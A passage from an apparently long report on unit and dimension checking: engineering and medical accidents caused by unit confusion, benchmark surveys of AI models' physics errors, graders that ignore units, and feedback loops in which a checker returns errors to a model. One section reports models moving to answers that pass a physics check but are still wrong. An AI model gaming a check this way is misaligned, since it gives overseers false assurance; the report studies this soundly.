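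The model can also get the labels wrong. A later version of the instructions tells it to make a best guess when a dimension is uncertain and to flag the uncertainty. The mismatch appears if the model labels the result of x divided by liquidity as a price because the variable is called `price`, but not if it derives the label from the formula, since both sides will then agree.

Once the labels exist, an ordinary program could compare them, as CamFort does with unit labels in Fortran comments. Trail of Bits suggests building such a checker on Slither, its analysis tool for Solidity. The model would then supply only the labels, and a person could check those against the documentation without trusting the model's arithmetic.

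## What accident records show about unit errors

Researchers found the bugs in robot and drone software by searching code, while accident investigators start with the damage and trace its causes. In the best-known accidents involving units, people confused two units of the same dimension, such as pounds and kilograms, so a dimension check would not have caught the mistake. A unit check could have helped only if the number had kept its unit as it passed between people or programs.

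| Case | What went wrong | Dimension check | Unit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | pound-seconds read as newton-seconds | missed | caught if the data file states its unit |
| Air Canada flight 143, 1983 | pounds of fuel taken for kilograms | missed | caught if the conversion factor has a unit |
| Korean Air flight 6316, 1999 | metres taken for feet | missed | caught if the altitude keeps its unit |
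| Hospital drug doses | pounds recorded as kilograms | missed | caught if the weight keeps its unit |
| Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996 | number too large for its storage | missed | missed |
| Laufenburg bridge, 2003 | height correction with the wrong sign | missed | missed |

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to observe the planet's weather and relay signals from a lander. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressed unevenly on its lopsided solar array, which built up momentum in the wheels, so the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to remove that momentum. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to account for.

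NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a unit error in thruster data. After each firing, a program on the ground calculated the impulse, which is force times time, and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds. Impulse has the same dimension vector in both units, (1, 1, −1) for length, mass and time, so a dimension check would not catch the error. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 10 newton-seconds, for example, appeared in the file as 2.25. The navigation software read this as 2.25 newton-seconds and underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

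A compiler can check units within a program, but not after the data are written to a file. Such a check might have caught the error in the program that wrote the file, because the thruster data there were in English units and the output was supposed to be metric. But someone would have had to label the output with the units the specification required, and the board found that the developers hadn't used the specification properly.

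The navigators could also have found the error without unit labels. Software on the spacecraft calculated the velocity changes correctly, in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these values with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem. Comparing them with the ground software's results would have shown a constant ratio of 4.45, the kind of clue that SA4U uses to tell centimetres from metres.

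Format errors made the files unusable for the first four months, but within a week of getting usable ones in April 1999, the navigators could see that the files understated the effect of the thruster firings. They had trouble telling by how much, because tracking showed only motion along the line from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. They tried to solve the problem by e-mail instead of through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies.

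The last planned course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach to Mars of 226 km. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it fell to 110 km. The lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive was 80 km. The operations team discussed another correction but hadn't prepared for one. NASA lost contact on 23 September, and navigators later estimated the true closest approach at 57 km. The unit error was discovered six days after the loss.

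The board named the unit error as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes:

1. Nobody identified the error in the modelled velocity changes.
2. The navigators didn't know the spacecraft well.
3. The team didn't make the extra course correction.
4. Systems engineers handled the transition from development to operations poorly.
5. Teams didn't communicate well with each other.
6. The project had too few navigators.
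7. Staff lacked training, including in the use of the file specification.
8. Testing didn't adequately cover the ground software.

The error also had a larger effect because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over every day to balance the pressure of sunlight, then dropped the plan without telling the navigation team. In a second report, NASA (2000) acknowledges that mistakes occur on all spacecraft projects. It criticises this project for cutting money and staff, and even more for its weak procedures for catching mistakes.

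### Fuel for Air Canada flight 143

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa. The captain, who also flew gliders, landed it without engine power on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely. The aircraft became known as the Gimli Glider.

The fuel gauges were blank when the crew took over in Montreal. Mechanics therefore measured the depth of the fuel with sticks in the tanks, and used a table to convert it to litres. The flight plan called for 22,300 kilograms, so they and the pilots also had to convert litres to kilograms. Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, the official inquiry into the accident, reconstructs the calculation:

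| Step | Montreal calculation | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Its mass | 13,597, taken as kilograms | 6,180 kilograms |
| Mass to add | 8,703, taken as kilograms | 16,120 kilograms |
| Volume to add | 4,916 litres | 20,036 litres |

They ordered about 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the flight needed, because they used 1.77, the number of pounds in a litre of fuel, instead of about 0.8, the number of kilograms. Most of Air Canada's aircraft still measured fuel in pounds, and apparently nobody had told the fuellers that the new 767s used kilograms.

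Pounds per litre and kilograms per litre are both mass over volume, so the calculation passes a dimension check. A unit check catches the error, because 7,682 litres times 1.77 pounds per litre gives 13,597 pounds, which can't be subtracted directly from 22,300 kilograms. But the fueller gave the 1.77 without a unit and called it "specific gravity". Properly, specific gravity is a substance's density divided by that of water, which is a pure number, and Lockwood calls the industry's use of the term a misnomer. Anyone who took the term literally could have spotted the mistake, because jet fuel is less dense than water, so its specific gravity can't be 1.77, and the flight manual gave it as 0.80.

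Repeating the calculation didn't help. In Ottawa, mechanics measured 11,430 litres. The captain correctly multiplied this by 1.78, again in pounds per litre, and got just over 20,000, about what he expected. Earlier, in Montreal, one mechanic had suspected that the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others.

Lockwood calls it "simplistic and inaccurate" to blame the accident on a metric mix-up. The rules didn't allow the aircraft to take off with blank gauges, and Air Canada had neither trained its staff to do the fuel calculation nor clearly assigned it to anyone. A unit check would have been one more safeguard among several that failed. The Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations* reports that Air Canada later changed the tables so nobody has to convert litres to kilograms by hand. Removing the step that went wrong is better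 than checking it.

### An altitude of 1,500

On 15 April 1999, a Korean Air cargo plane took off from Shanghai. According to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, controllers first cleared it to 900 metres and then told it to climb to 1,500 metres, or about 4,900 feet. When the plane reached 4,500 feet, the captain asked about the assigned altitude, and the first officer twice wrongly confirmed that it was 1,500 feet. The captain thought he was 3,000 feet too high and pushed the nose down hard. Based on times from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the plane hit the ground 16 seconds later. The crash killed the crew of three and five people on the ground. The joint investigation attributed the crash to both the wrong altitude and the captain's abrupt use of the controls.

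The controller had stated the unit, but the crew lost track of it. No program was involved, so there was nothing to run a unit check on. A cockpit device that stored the clearance as "1,500 metres" and displayed it in feet could have cleared up the confusion. The instructions themselves could also have alerted the crew, because the controller had told them to climb, and 1,500 feet is lower than the 900 metres (about 2,950 feet) of the earlier clearance.

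### Pounds recorded as kilograms

Doctors prescribe many drugs in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so recording a weight in pounds as kilograms more than doubles the dose. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) describes a patient who needed 20 milligrams per kilogram of phenobarbital, a seizure drug. The patient weighed 55.7 pounds, but the hospital recorded 55.7 kilograms. Staff gave 1,100 milligrams instead of 505, and the patient ended up on a ventilator.

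In another case, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kilograms for a patient who needed alteplase, which dissolves blood clots. The patient received about 81 milligrams instead of 65.4 and had serious bleeding in the chest. The recorded weight was 120 per cent too high, but the overdose was only 24 per cent, partly because a nurse or doctor noticed the error and stopped the drip early. The usual 0.9 milligrams per kilogram would have given 144 milligrams, but the pharmacy had also prepared only 90, a standard maximum for this drug that works without any information about units.

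The software's formula was right in both cases. It multiplied milligrams per kilogram by a number in a field for kilograms, so a unit check inside the program would have passed. The check would have to start at the scale, and the unit would have to be carried into the record with the weight. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, which published the cases, recommends weighing patients and recording their weights only in metric units.

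The Authority's database also gives an idea of how common such errors are. Of 1,291 reports about patient weights between December 2008 and November 2015, 300 (23 per cent) involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. An earlier article from the Authority, *Medication Errors* (2009), found 129 such cases among 479 reports (27 per cent). It sorted each report into one category, so one can estimate what each check could have caught if every number had carried its unit:

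| Type of error | Reports | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds confused with kilograms | 129 | unit check |
| Height or temperature confused with weight | 4 | dimension check or unit check |
| Ideal body weight confused with actual weight | 11 | neither |
| Other known errors, such as missing or badly estimated weights | 209 | probably neither |
| Not enough information | 126 | unknown |

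A dimension check could have caught 4 of these errors, and a unit check could have caught 133. Bailey and colleagues describe a later case that a dimension check could have caught. A pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the field for the dose of heparin, which prevents clotting, so the patient received 72 units per kilogram per hour instead of 12. The software warned that the dose was too high, but the pharmacist overrode the alert. The pump's software then alerted the nurse, who bypassed it by programming the pump manually. People might also have ignored a third warning from a dimension check. A brain scan found no sign of bleeding.

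These percentages are shares of the reports about patient weights, not of all doses or medication errors. *Medication Errors* cites a study of 1,120 patients in which missing or wrong weights accounted for 3.7 per cent of medication errors. If a quarter of those involved confusing pounds with kilograms, that confusion would account for about 1 per cent of medication errors. This is a crude estimate because the figures come from different hospitals and years. Of the 1,291 later reports, which cover every type of weight error, only 11 involved harm to the patient.

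### Failures with consistent units

Other famous failures had nothing to do with units. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The program converted a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The navigation computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

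Both checks would have passed this conversion, because the quantity had the same unit before and after. The choice of unit can still affect whether a value overflows, since a 16-bit integer can hold speeds up to 32,767 m/s when they are stored in metres per second, but only up to about 328 m/s when they are stored in centimetres per second. A unit check would accept either unit if it were used consistently. Nobody ran a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data, which the Board concluded would have exposed the fault.

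The bridge at Laufenburg, on the Rhine between Germany and Switzerland, was a cheaper failure. Shortly before Christmas 2003, the builders discovered that the German and Swiss parts differed in height by 54 centimetres. *Laufenburg, eine geteilte Stadt, die zusammengehört* (2016), an article in Schweizer Gemeinde, a magazine for Swiss local authorities, explains that Germany measures heights from the level of the North Sea and Switzerland from that of the Mediterranean, and that the two systems differ by 27 centimetres. The planners corrected for this in the wrong direction, presumably because someone turned a plus into a minus, which doubled the difference. The bridge opened a year later with a roadway that rises slightly towards the middle.

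The same point has a larger height in the Swiss system than in the German one. BKG's *The projects "D-A-CH Geoid" and "European Alps Geoid"*, from Germany's federal mapping agency, lists a point near Laufenburg at 300.48 metres in the current German system and 300.79 in the Swiss one. The difference for the bridge was 27 centimetres, so a German height of 300.00 metres should become 300.27 in Switzerland. Subtracting the 27 centimetres instead of adding them gives 299.73, which is 54 centimetres too low.

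All of these numbers are in metres, so both checks pass. German and Swiss heights are measured from different zeros, as Celsius and kelvin temperatures are, so a program could treat them as separate types. It would then reject an unconverted height, but the planners did convert theirs, with the wrong sign. They could have caught the error by testing the conversion on a point with a known height in both systems.

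### Errors that leave no accident report

These accidents show that a unit error can destroy a spacecraft or make a patient's treatment unsafe. They can't show how often unit errors cause accidents, because writers retell the Mars and Gimli stories for their unit errors, and Ariane and Laufenburg are included here as contrasts. It is also hard to say how many accidents a unit check would have prevented, since each inquiry found several other failures that contributed.

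Errors that engineers catch early rarely appear in accident reports. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board remarks that reviews in a programme of that size deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". Dimension errors may be especially likely to be caught early, because a formula with the wrong power of time tends to give absurd results as soon as someone tries different inputs, while fuel figures that are all 2.2 times too large can look normal. The accidents therefore don't show that dimension checks are useless. Surveys of robot code, which don't depend on anything having gone wrong, found hundreds of dimensional inconsistencies.

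The records are even less informative about AI, because people made all of these errors before language models were in common use. The cases therefore can't show how often a model's unit errors cause harm. But a model that receives a fuel factor of 1.77 or a patient's weight of 55.7 with no unit is missing the same information that the people in Montreal and Pennsylvania were missing. It can infer the wrong unit from context, as they did, and then calculate correctly with it. Software that rejects numbers without units would guard against this, whether a person or a model does the calculation.

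## How many model errors a unit check can see

Several research teams have sorted AI models' wrong answers by cause, and they labelled few or none of them as unit errors. A dimension check would catch more than those few, because it also rejects some algebra mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured how many more.

### Surveys of wrong answers

Four of the surveys cover physics. *CMPhysBench*, a set of 520 problems in condensed matter physics, used GPT-4o to infer the reason for each wrong answer and assign it to one of eight classes. It left out Grok 4, the best model, because Grok 4 doesn't show its reasoning. The 2026 revision of *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, first published in 2025) tested 53 models on 1,034 problems from PhD qualifying exams, then examined the errors of one mid-ranked model, Qwen3.5-9B. For *UGPhysics* (2025), a set of 5,520 undergraduate problems, human annotators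 sorted 100 of o1-mini's wrong answers; o1-mini is an outdated model from 2024. *PhysElite* sampled 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers at random.

The fifth survey, *The ORCA Benchmark* by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, covers everyday calculation. It tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 tasks, such as working out compound interest or a body mass index. Each chatbot got between 45 and 63 per cent right.

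| Survey | Wrong answers sorted | Largest classes | Unit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CMPhysBench* | all models except Grok 4 | misused concepts or models (52% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking), mathematics or logic (typically 20–30%) | under 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 173, selected | wrong or missing physics (23%), misread figures (20%), calculation (16%), wrong form of answer (16%) | no such class |
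| *UGPhysics* | 100 | flawed reasoning, missing knowledge, wrong application | not a main class |
| *PhysElite* | 100, random | misread physical situation (31%), misapplied laws (25%), algebra (18%) | no such class |
| Herambourg and colleagues | about 1,140 | rounding (35%), arithmetic (33%), wrong formula (13%) | 0.0% |

The percentages are rough. Zhao and colleagues chose answers whose error was easy to identify, so their shares may not hold for all of the model's errors. GPT-4o's judgments of condensed matter physics are doubtful, since its scores for *CMPhysBench* answers had a correlation of only 0.56 with those of human experts. Still, in all the physics surveys, models mostly went wrong by choosing the wrong concept or law or by making mathematical mistakes.

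Many of these errors would pass a dimension check. Zhao and colleagues describe answers in which the model dropped a minus sign, left out the Lorentz factor (a pure number) and swapped two radii. None of these errors changes the dimensions. In another case, the model computed the average value of a measurement when the question asked for a probability. A check would catch that if the measured quantity has a dimension, because a probability has none. Herambourg and colleagues print seven sample errors. Six are wrong numbers in the right unit, including an area too small by a factor of six, and the seventh is a refusal to answer.

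### Unit errors under other names

The surveys sort errors by cause, but a dimension check responds to a symptom that several causes share. A sample problem from Zhao and colleagues shows the difference. Two insulating materials each fill half of a spherical capacitor with inner radius a and outer radius b, and its capacitance is

$$C = 2\pi(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)\,\frac{ab}{b-a}.$$

The permittivities ε₁ and ε₂ have the dimension of capacitance divided by length, and the fraction is a length. If a model drops the b in the numerator while simplifying, the fraction becomes a pure number, the right-hand side is no longer a capacitance, and the check rejects the equation. A person sorting errors would call this a calculation error. Writing b + a instead of b − a would get the same label, but that error passes the check.

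The instructions for sorting errors can completely hide which ones a dimension check would catch. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level physics, requires exactly one label for each part of a problem. The choices for a wrong answer are a wrong formula or concept, an invalid derivation, a calculation error and an incomplete answer. Any error a dimension check would have caught is counted under one of those four labels. *CMPhysBench* has a class for unit errors, but it puts misuse of "variables or units" in a separate class called notational inconsistency.

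Herambourg and colleagues' count of zero unit errors is especially misleading. They have a class for unit errors, but two of their other classes also include errors that a unit check could catch. Their example of a wrong assumption is using the gas constant without converting the temperature to kelvin, and their example of a wrong parameter is treating an annual interest rate of 5 per cent as a monthly one. Wrong assumptions made up 11.8 per cent of the errors and wrong parameters 4.7 per cent, but they don't report how many of these involved units.

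Unit problems look much more common when researchers score the unit separately. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) did this for 420 calculations about the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. The model GLM-5 answered every question, but its unit didn't match the reference in 13.8 per cent of cases. Its number was missing or off by half or more in only 9.8 per cent, so in at least 4 per cent the unit didn't match even though the number was off by less than half. The weakest model's unit didn't match in 81 per cent of cases.

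These figures are not rates of dimension errors, because a mismatch can probably also mean that the model left out the unit or wrote it in a form the software didn't recognise, and some of the questions ask for a derivation. But they show how much the count depends on the method. When a language model tagged the errors in the same benchmark, the most common tag was the wrong choice of formula, at about 18 per cent.

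### Graders that ignore units

A survey can count an error only if the grader marks the answer wrong. To allow for different units, the first stage of grading in *UGPhysics* writes each numerical answer in scientific notation and compares only the digits in front of the power of ten. If the reference is 0.055 seconds, the grader rightly accepts 55 milliseconds, but it also accepts 55 seconds, which is a thousand times too long. For formulas, this stage removes all physical constants before comparing. A model that gives an energy as ω instead of ħω, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, would therefore pass, although ω alone is a frequency. Such cases are probably rare, because the full procedure agreed with human graders on 98 of 100 answers.

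*BioDimBench*, a 2026 benchmark of biomedical calculations, tests what happens when a grader ignores units. It has 500 word problems, generated from templates, on subjects such as doses and dilutions. The 3,000 candidate solutions include correct ones and ones with a planted error. There are five kinds of planted error:

- an arithmetic slip
- a wrong formula
- a wrong unit
- a wrong conversion
- a plausible number with the wrong unit

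A grader that compared only the numbers caught 60 per cent of the wrong solutions (recall 0.600), while one that also compared the units caught them all (recall 1.000). These results fit a design with one correct and five corrupted solutions per problem, where two of the five corruptions change only the unit.

The result shows that a grader which ignores units can accept many wrong answers, such as 5 grams when the correct dose is 5 milligrams. The result doesn't show how often models make such mistakes, because the developers planted the errors and chose how many involved units. Both graders also had the reference solution. A check given only the expected unit would probably have caught just the two kinds of error with a wrong unit, which made up 40 per cent of the errors, because an arithmetic slip changes the number but not the unit.

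Programmers can fix the graders easily by converting units before comparing. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.physics_verifier* does this with SymPy. Take the reference answer of 0.055 seconds again:

| Model's answer | After conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55 ms | 0.055 s | accepted |
| 55 s | 55 s | rejected, wrong value |
| 0.055 m | no conversion possible | rejected, wrong unit |

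If the software can't read the model's unit, it treats the unit as wrong, so an unusual abbreviation can cause a false alarm.

Some graders need a rule beyond unit conversion. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests calculations from medical physics, where radiation doses may be in grays or sieverts. Both units equal one joule per kilogram, but the gray measures absorbed energy and the sievert also accounts for how harmful the radiation is. Nusrat's grader converts other units but treats grays and sieverts as different quantities, much as McKeever's named quantities separate torque from energy.

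All of these graders need the correct answer, so they can't check a new result.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures the recall of a dimension check on errors that models make unprompted. Researchers could measure it by running a dimension checker on every line of a random sample of a current model's solutions, then counting the rejections among right and wrong solutions. No published study seems to have done this. Such a study would not need to be large. If the checker rejected 10 of 200 wrong solutions, the estimated recall would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 9 per cent.

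The closest published count is in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026). Three models wrote simulation programs, and an automatic verifier checked the physics in them. Of the 348 programs that ran, 180 had a violation. Wrong coefficients were the most common violation, appearing in 104 programs, followed by wrong boundary conditions in 83. The verifier checks much more than dimensions. A dimension check would catch a wrong coefficient only if the mistake changed the coefficient's dimension and the program recorded what that dimension should be.

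*PhysElite* allows a rough estimate. Of its 100 wrong answers, 18 had algebra errors. If a quarter of those changed a dimension, which is only an assumption, the check would catch four or five, and it might also catch a few of the misapplied laws. A recall of around 5 per cent therefore seems plausible for olympiad problems. These problems suit the check fairly well, because about three-quarters of the reference answers are formulas or equations, which contain more to test than a number with a unit. Another 11 per cent are qualitative conclusions, which usually contain nothing to test.

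Recall also depends on how much of the output the software can read. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports this limit for a different kind of checker, which could extract a usable claim about a crystal's symmetry from only 54 per cent of the relevant outputs and could correct nothing in the rest. A dimension checker that can read only half of a model's derivations will miss about half of the errors it could otherwise catch.

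Newer models may make even fewer errors that a unit check can catch. In Nusrat's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction in 19 of 20 calculations of how long to run a treatment beam. The correction is the square of a ratio of two distances, so it is a pure number and omitting it doesn't change the dimensions. In Nusrat's worked example, omitting it changes the result by 3 per cent, so the answer also looks reasonable. The four best models had only nine answers marked wrong between them, four of them because of flaws in the benchmark's questions. Three of the five real errors were misplaced decimal points, which a unit check can't catch either.

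### What a warning is worth

A check with low recall can still be useful if most of its warnings are right. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 solutions, 200 are wrong. A check that catches 5 per cent of the wrong solutions and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the correct ones would flag 10 wrong solutions and 16 correct ones, so only 38 per cent of its warnings would be right. Throwing out all 26 would raise the share of correct solutions from 80 to 80.5 per cent.

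In general, if a share p of the solutions is correct, the recall is r and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,r}{(1-p)\,r + p f}.$$

The next table varies the numbers, which are still hypothetical.

| Wrong solutions per 1,000 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real errors flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
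| 200 | 5% | 2% | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| 200 | 20% | 2% | 40 | 16 | 71% |
| 200 | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 200 | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| 500 | 5% | 2% | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 1 | about 20 | 5% |

For a given proportion p of correct solutions, the share of warnings that are right depends only on the ratio of r, the fraction of wrong solutions flagged, to f, the fraction of correct solutions flagged. Catching four times as many errors therefore raises that share exactly as much as cutting false alarms to a quarter. For at least half the warnings to be right, r/f must be at least p/(1 − p), which is 4 when 80 per cent of solutions are correct and 49 when 98 per cent are.

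Warnings therefore become less reliable as models improve. GPT-6 Astra solves 90.4 per cent of the problems without figures in Zhao and colleagues' test set. A unit check with a recall of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would flag about 5 wrong solutions and 18 correct ones in 1,000 of the model's solutions to these problems.

Researchers have found the same effect with other kinds of checkers. Nusrat asked language models to check a colleague's calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Nusrat estimates that if only 1 per cent of calculations were wrong, at most 9 per cent of the seven weaker models' alarms would be real when the models saw only the colleague's result. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for invented references in papers. If 2 per cent of references are invented, only about 16 per cent of the best independent tool's warnings are correct.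 In both cases, recall is roughly 10 times the false-alarm rate, which is four times the ratio in the first row of the table.

Whether such a check is worth using depends on what happens to the flagged solutions. If a person reviews them, even the check in the first row helps, because the reviewer finds 10 errors in the 26 flagged solutions and would find only about 5 in 26 random ones. If a program discards them automatically, it removes 10 wrong solutions but also loses 16 correct ones. This makes sense only if a wrong solution does more than 1.6 times as much harm as losing a correct one. That may well be true for drug doses, but probably not for homework help.

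Recall may stay low whatever developers do, so reducing false alarms is the more promising way to improve the check. The rule for combining dimensions is exact, so false alarms come mainly from the check's inputs. Models leave units off constants such as 9.8, set the speed of light to 1, or copy the deliberate unit mismatches common in robot code. A language model that supplies the dimensions may also get them wrong, as the weakest model in the trials for *AI Buckingham* sometimes did.

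A checker could give no verdict when a symbol's meaning is unclear. Suppose this lowers recall from 5 to 4 per cent but cuts the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent. In the batch with 200 wrong solutions, the check would then miss 192 of them and flag 8, along with one or two correct solutions, so more than 80 per cent of its warnings would be right.

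## Giving unit checks to a model while it works

A warning from a unit check can lead someone to discard a solution, but it can also go back to the model that wrote it. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes repair loops of this kind as a trend in many sciences. With a unit checker, the loop works as follows:

1. The model proposes an equation or a program.
2. The checker tests it and reports where it fails, for example "line 4: the left side is a time, the right side is 1/time".
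3. The model revises its work.
4. The loop repeats until the check passes or the model has used a fixed number of rounds.

A model that wrote √(g/L) for the period of a pendulum would get that message and could invert the fraction. The limit on rounds matters because unit checkers can raise false alarms. The loop in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which produces engineering models, ends only when the checker reports no errors. If a unit checker wrongly rejected T = 2√L, such a loop would continue until the model changed a correct formula.

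### Rejecting, choosing and repairing

A developer can use the same check to reject an answer, to choose among several answers, or to ask for a repair. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the check catches 60 of them. Rejecting those 60 leaves 940 answers, of which 74.5 per cent are correct. If the model instead revises the 60, correcting half and leaving the other half wrong but able to pass the check, all 1,000 answers pass and 73 per cent are correct. The user gets 30 more correct answers, but each passing answer is slightly less likely to be correct. Repair would make a passing answer more reliable than rejection does only if over 74.5 per cent of the repaired answers were right.

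*DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) compares using a checker to choose among a model's attempts with using it to guide repairs. The checker tests claims that two quantum field theories describe the same physics at low energies. Like a dimension check, it tests conditions that a true claim must meet but a false one can also meet. Yu deliberately broke 145 claims and asked models to edit them until they passed. Allowing up to five tries, and telling the model only that its last try had failed, raised the success rate over a single try by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 for Qwen-Plus. Naming the failed conditions added 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-Chat.

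With eleven attempts allowed, DeepSeek-Chat scored 10.3 points higher by starting afresh each time until an answer passed. Qwen-Plus scored 14.7 points higher with a sequence that included feedback. Developers therefore have to test which method suits a given model.

Weak models may not benefit from error messages. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), seeing an action fail made six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters more inclined to repeat it, relative to the correct action. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), Claude Opus and Fable could use a detailed report of failures to repair a specification, but the smaller Haiku couldn't.

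### Code written against physical tests

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, describe a system in which a human expert writes tests from basic physical facts before any code exists. The "unit" in the title refers chiefly to unit tests, small tests of single parts of a program. One agent plans, another writes several candidate programs, and a third fixes crashes. A fourth runs the expert's tests, and failures go back to the planner.

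The task was to calculate how long a mixture of hydrogen and air at 1,300 K takes to ignite. The program could look up gas properties in Cantera, a chemistry library, but had to do the integration over time itself. For a reactor of this kind, Sharma and Raman list five typical tests:

- The mass fractions of the chemicals add up to 1.
- Pressure, density and temperature obey the gas law.
- Temperatures, pressures and fractions stay within physical limits.
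- The amount of nitrogen, which doesn't react, stays the same.
- Enthalpies are in joules per kilogram and production rates in kilograms per cubic metre per second.

Only the last check is about dimensions. The first has a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶, which is stricter than it looks. The closest number to 1 that a computer normally stores is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ away, so a correct program could fail the check through rounding.

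ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code all failed the task, as did two open models without the tests. The system built from those two models succeeded in four of five runs, typically after five or six rounds, and ran out of budget in the other run. Its results differed from those of an expert's program by 0.003 per cent on average.

The published code shows what a dimension check could have contributed:

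| Model | Error in its program | Dimension check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | formula for constant pressure used at constant volume | missed |
| GPT-OSS-20B, first version | proportions by number of molecules used as proportions by mass | missed |
| GPT-OSS-20B, second version | energy per kilogram multiplied by a rate in kilomoles | caught |

In the first row, the model used enthalpy where it needed internal energy, and both are in joules per kilogram. The third program also crashed, so a person would have noticed a problem anyway. Sharma and Raman didn't run the system without the dimension test, and the one test failure they describe came from a wrong set of chemical reactions, so their result doesn't show that checking dimensions helped. The result is encouraging for expert tests in general, though it rests on one task, and the baselines apparently never saw the tests.

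### Passing answers that are still wrong

In *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured how a feedback loop changes models' answers. Four models read the positions of peaks from X-ray diffraction patterns and Raman spectra, which help identify a material. A program checked whether there was a real peak near the stated position. If not, the model was told of the violation and could revise its answer up to twice. These checks test physics rather than units, but a correct answer must pass them, just as it must pass a unit check.

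Kurban and colleagues count an answer as repaired if it failed before the loop and passed after it, and as spoiled if the reverse happened. They also tried two prompts that gave no information from the checker:

| Instruction to the model | Answers | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise in response to a reported violation | 545 | 89 | 0 | +16 points |
| Double-check the answer | 542 | 29 | 34 | −1 point |
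| Reconsider the answer | 562 | 15 | 24 | −2 points |

The zero follows from the design, because the loop never revises an answer that passes. The other prompts applied to every answer, including those that were fine. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) cites a similar explanation for earlier reports of models correcting themselves: the experimenters had told the models when to stop. But knowing when to stop can't fully explain these results, because the loop also repaired at least three times as many answers as either prompt.

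After the loop, 57 per cent of the answers passed, but only 29.8 per cent of the diffraction answers and 9.9 per cent of the Raman answers were accurate by a tighter standard. Kurban and colleagues conclude that most of the gain was "retreat, not correction", meaning that models moved to values that pass the check but are wrong. This is plausible, but they don't report how accurate the same answers were before the loop, so we can't tell how many of the 89 repairs were correct.

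They left microscope images out of the loop because an error message would have contained the conversion factor and so given away the answer. Unit errors were common in these images. Of 93 confirmed violations, 61 per cent came from misreading the unit on the scale bar or converting it wrongly, although the check flagged only objects larger than the whole image, which favours errors of that size. A message such as "expected metres, got feet" gives a model similar help while it works, but the repaired answer is then weak evidence of what the model can do alone.

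Kurban and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict violations from the text alone, without the reference data that the checks need. When tested on familiar kinds of violation, the model caught 71 per cent of them, and 77 per cent of its warnings were right. It did about as well as chance on kinds left out of its training. A dimension checker doesn't have this weakness, because the rule for adding exponents is the same in every field.

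### Physics problems in Lean

In Lean, the checker can test a whole proof as well as its dimensions. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a library, PhysLib, of the seven SI base units and common physical laws, along with 200 university and competition problems written in Lean. Variables have types such as `Length` and `Speed`. In one problem, a body's position is 3t² − 2t in metres and seconds, and the model must prove that its acceleration is 6 m/s² and its starting speed is −2 m/s. People wrote the problem statement, including the answer, so the model supplies only the proof.

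Each model had 16 attempts per problem, and one accepted proof was enough. Lean was therefore choosing among candidates, not asking for repairs.

| Model | Solved without PhysLib in the prompt | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
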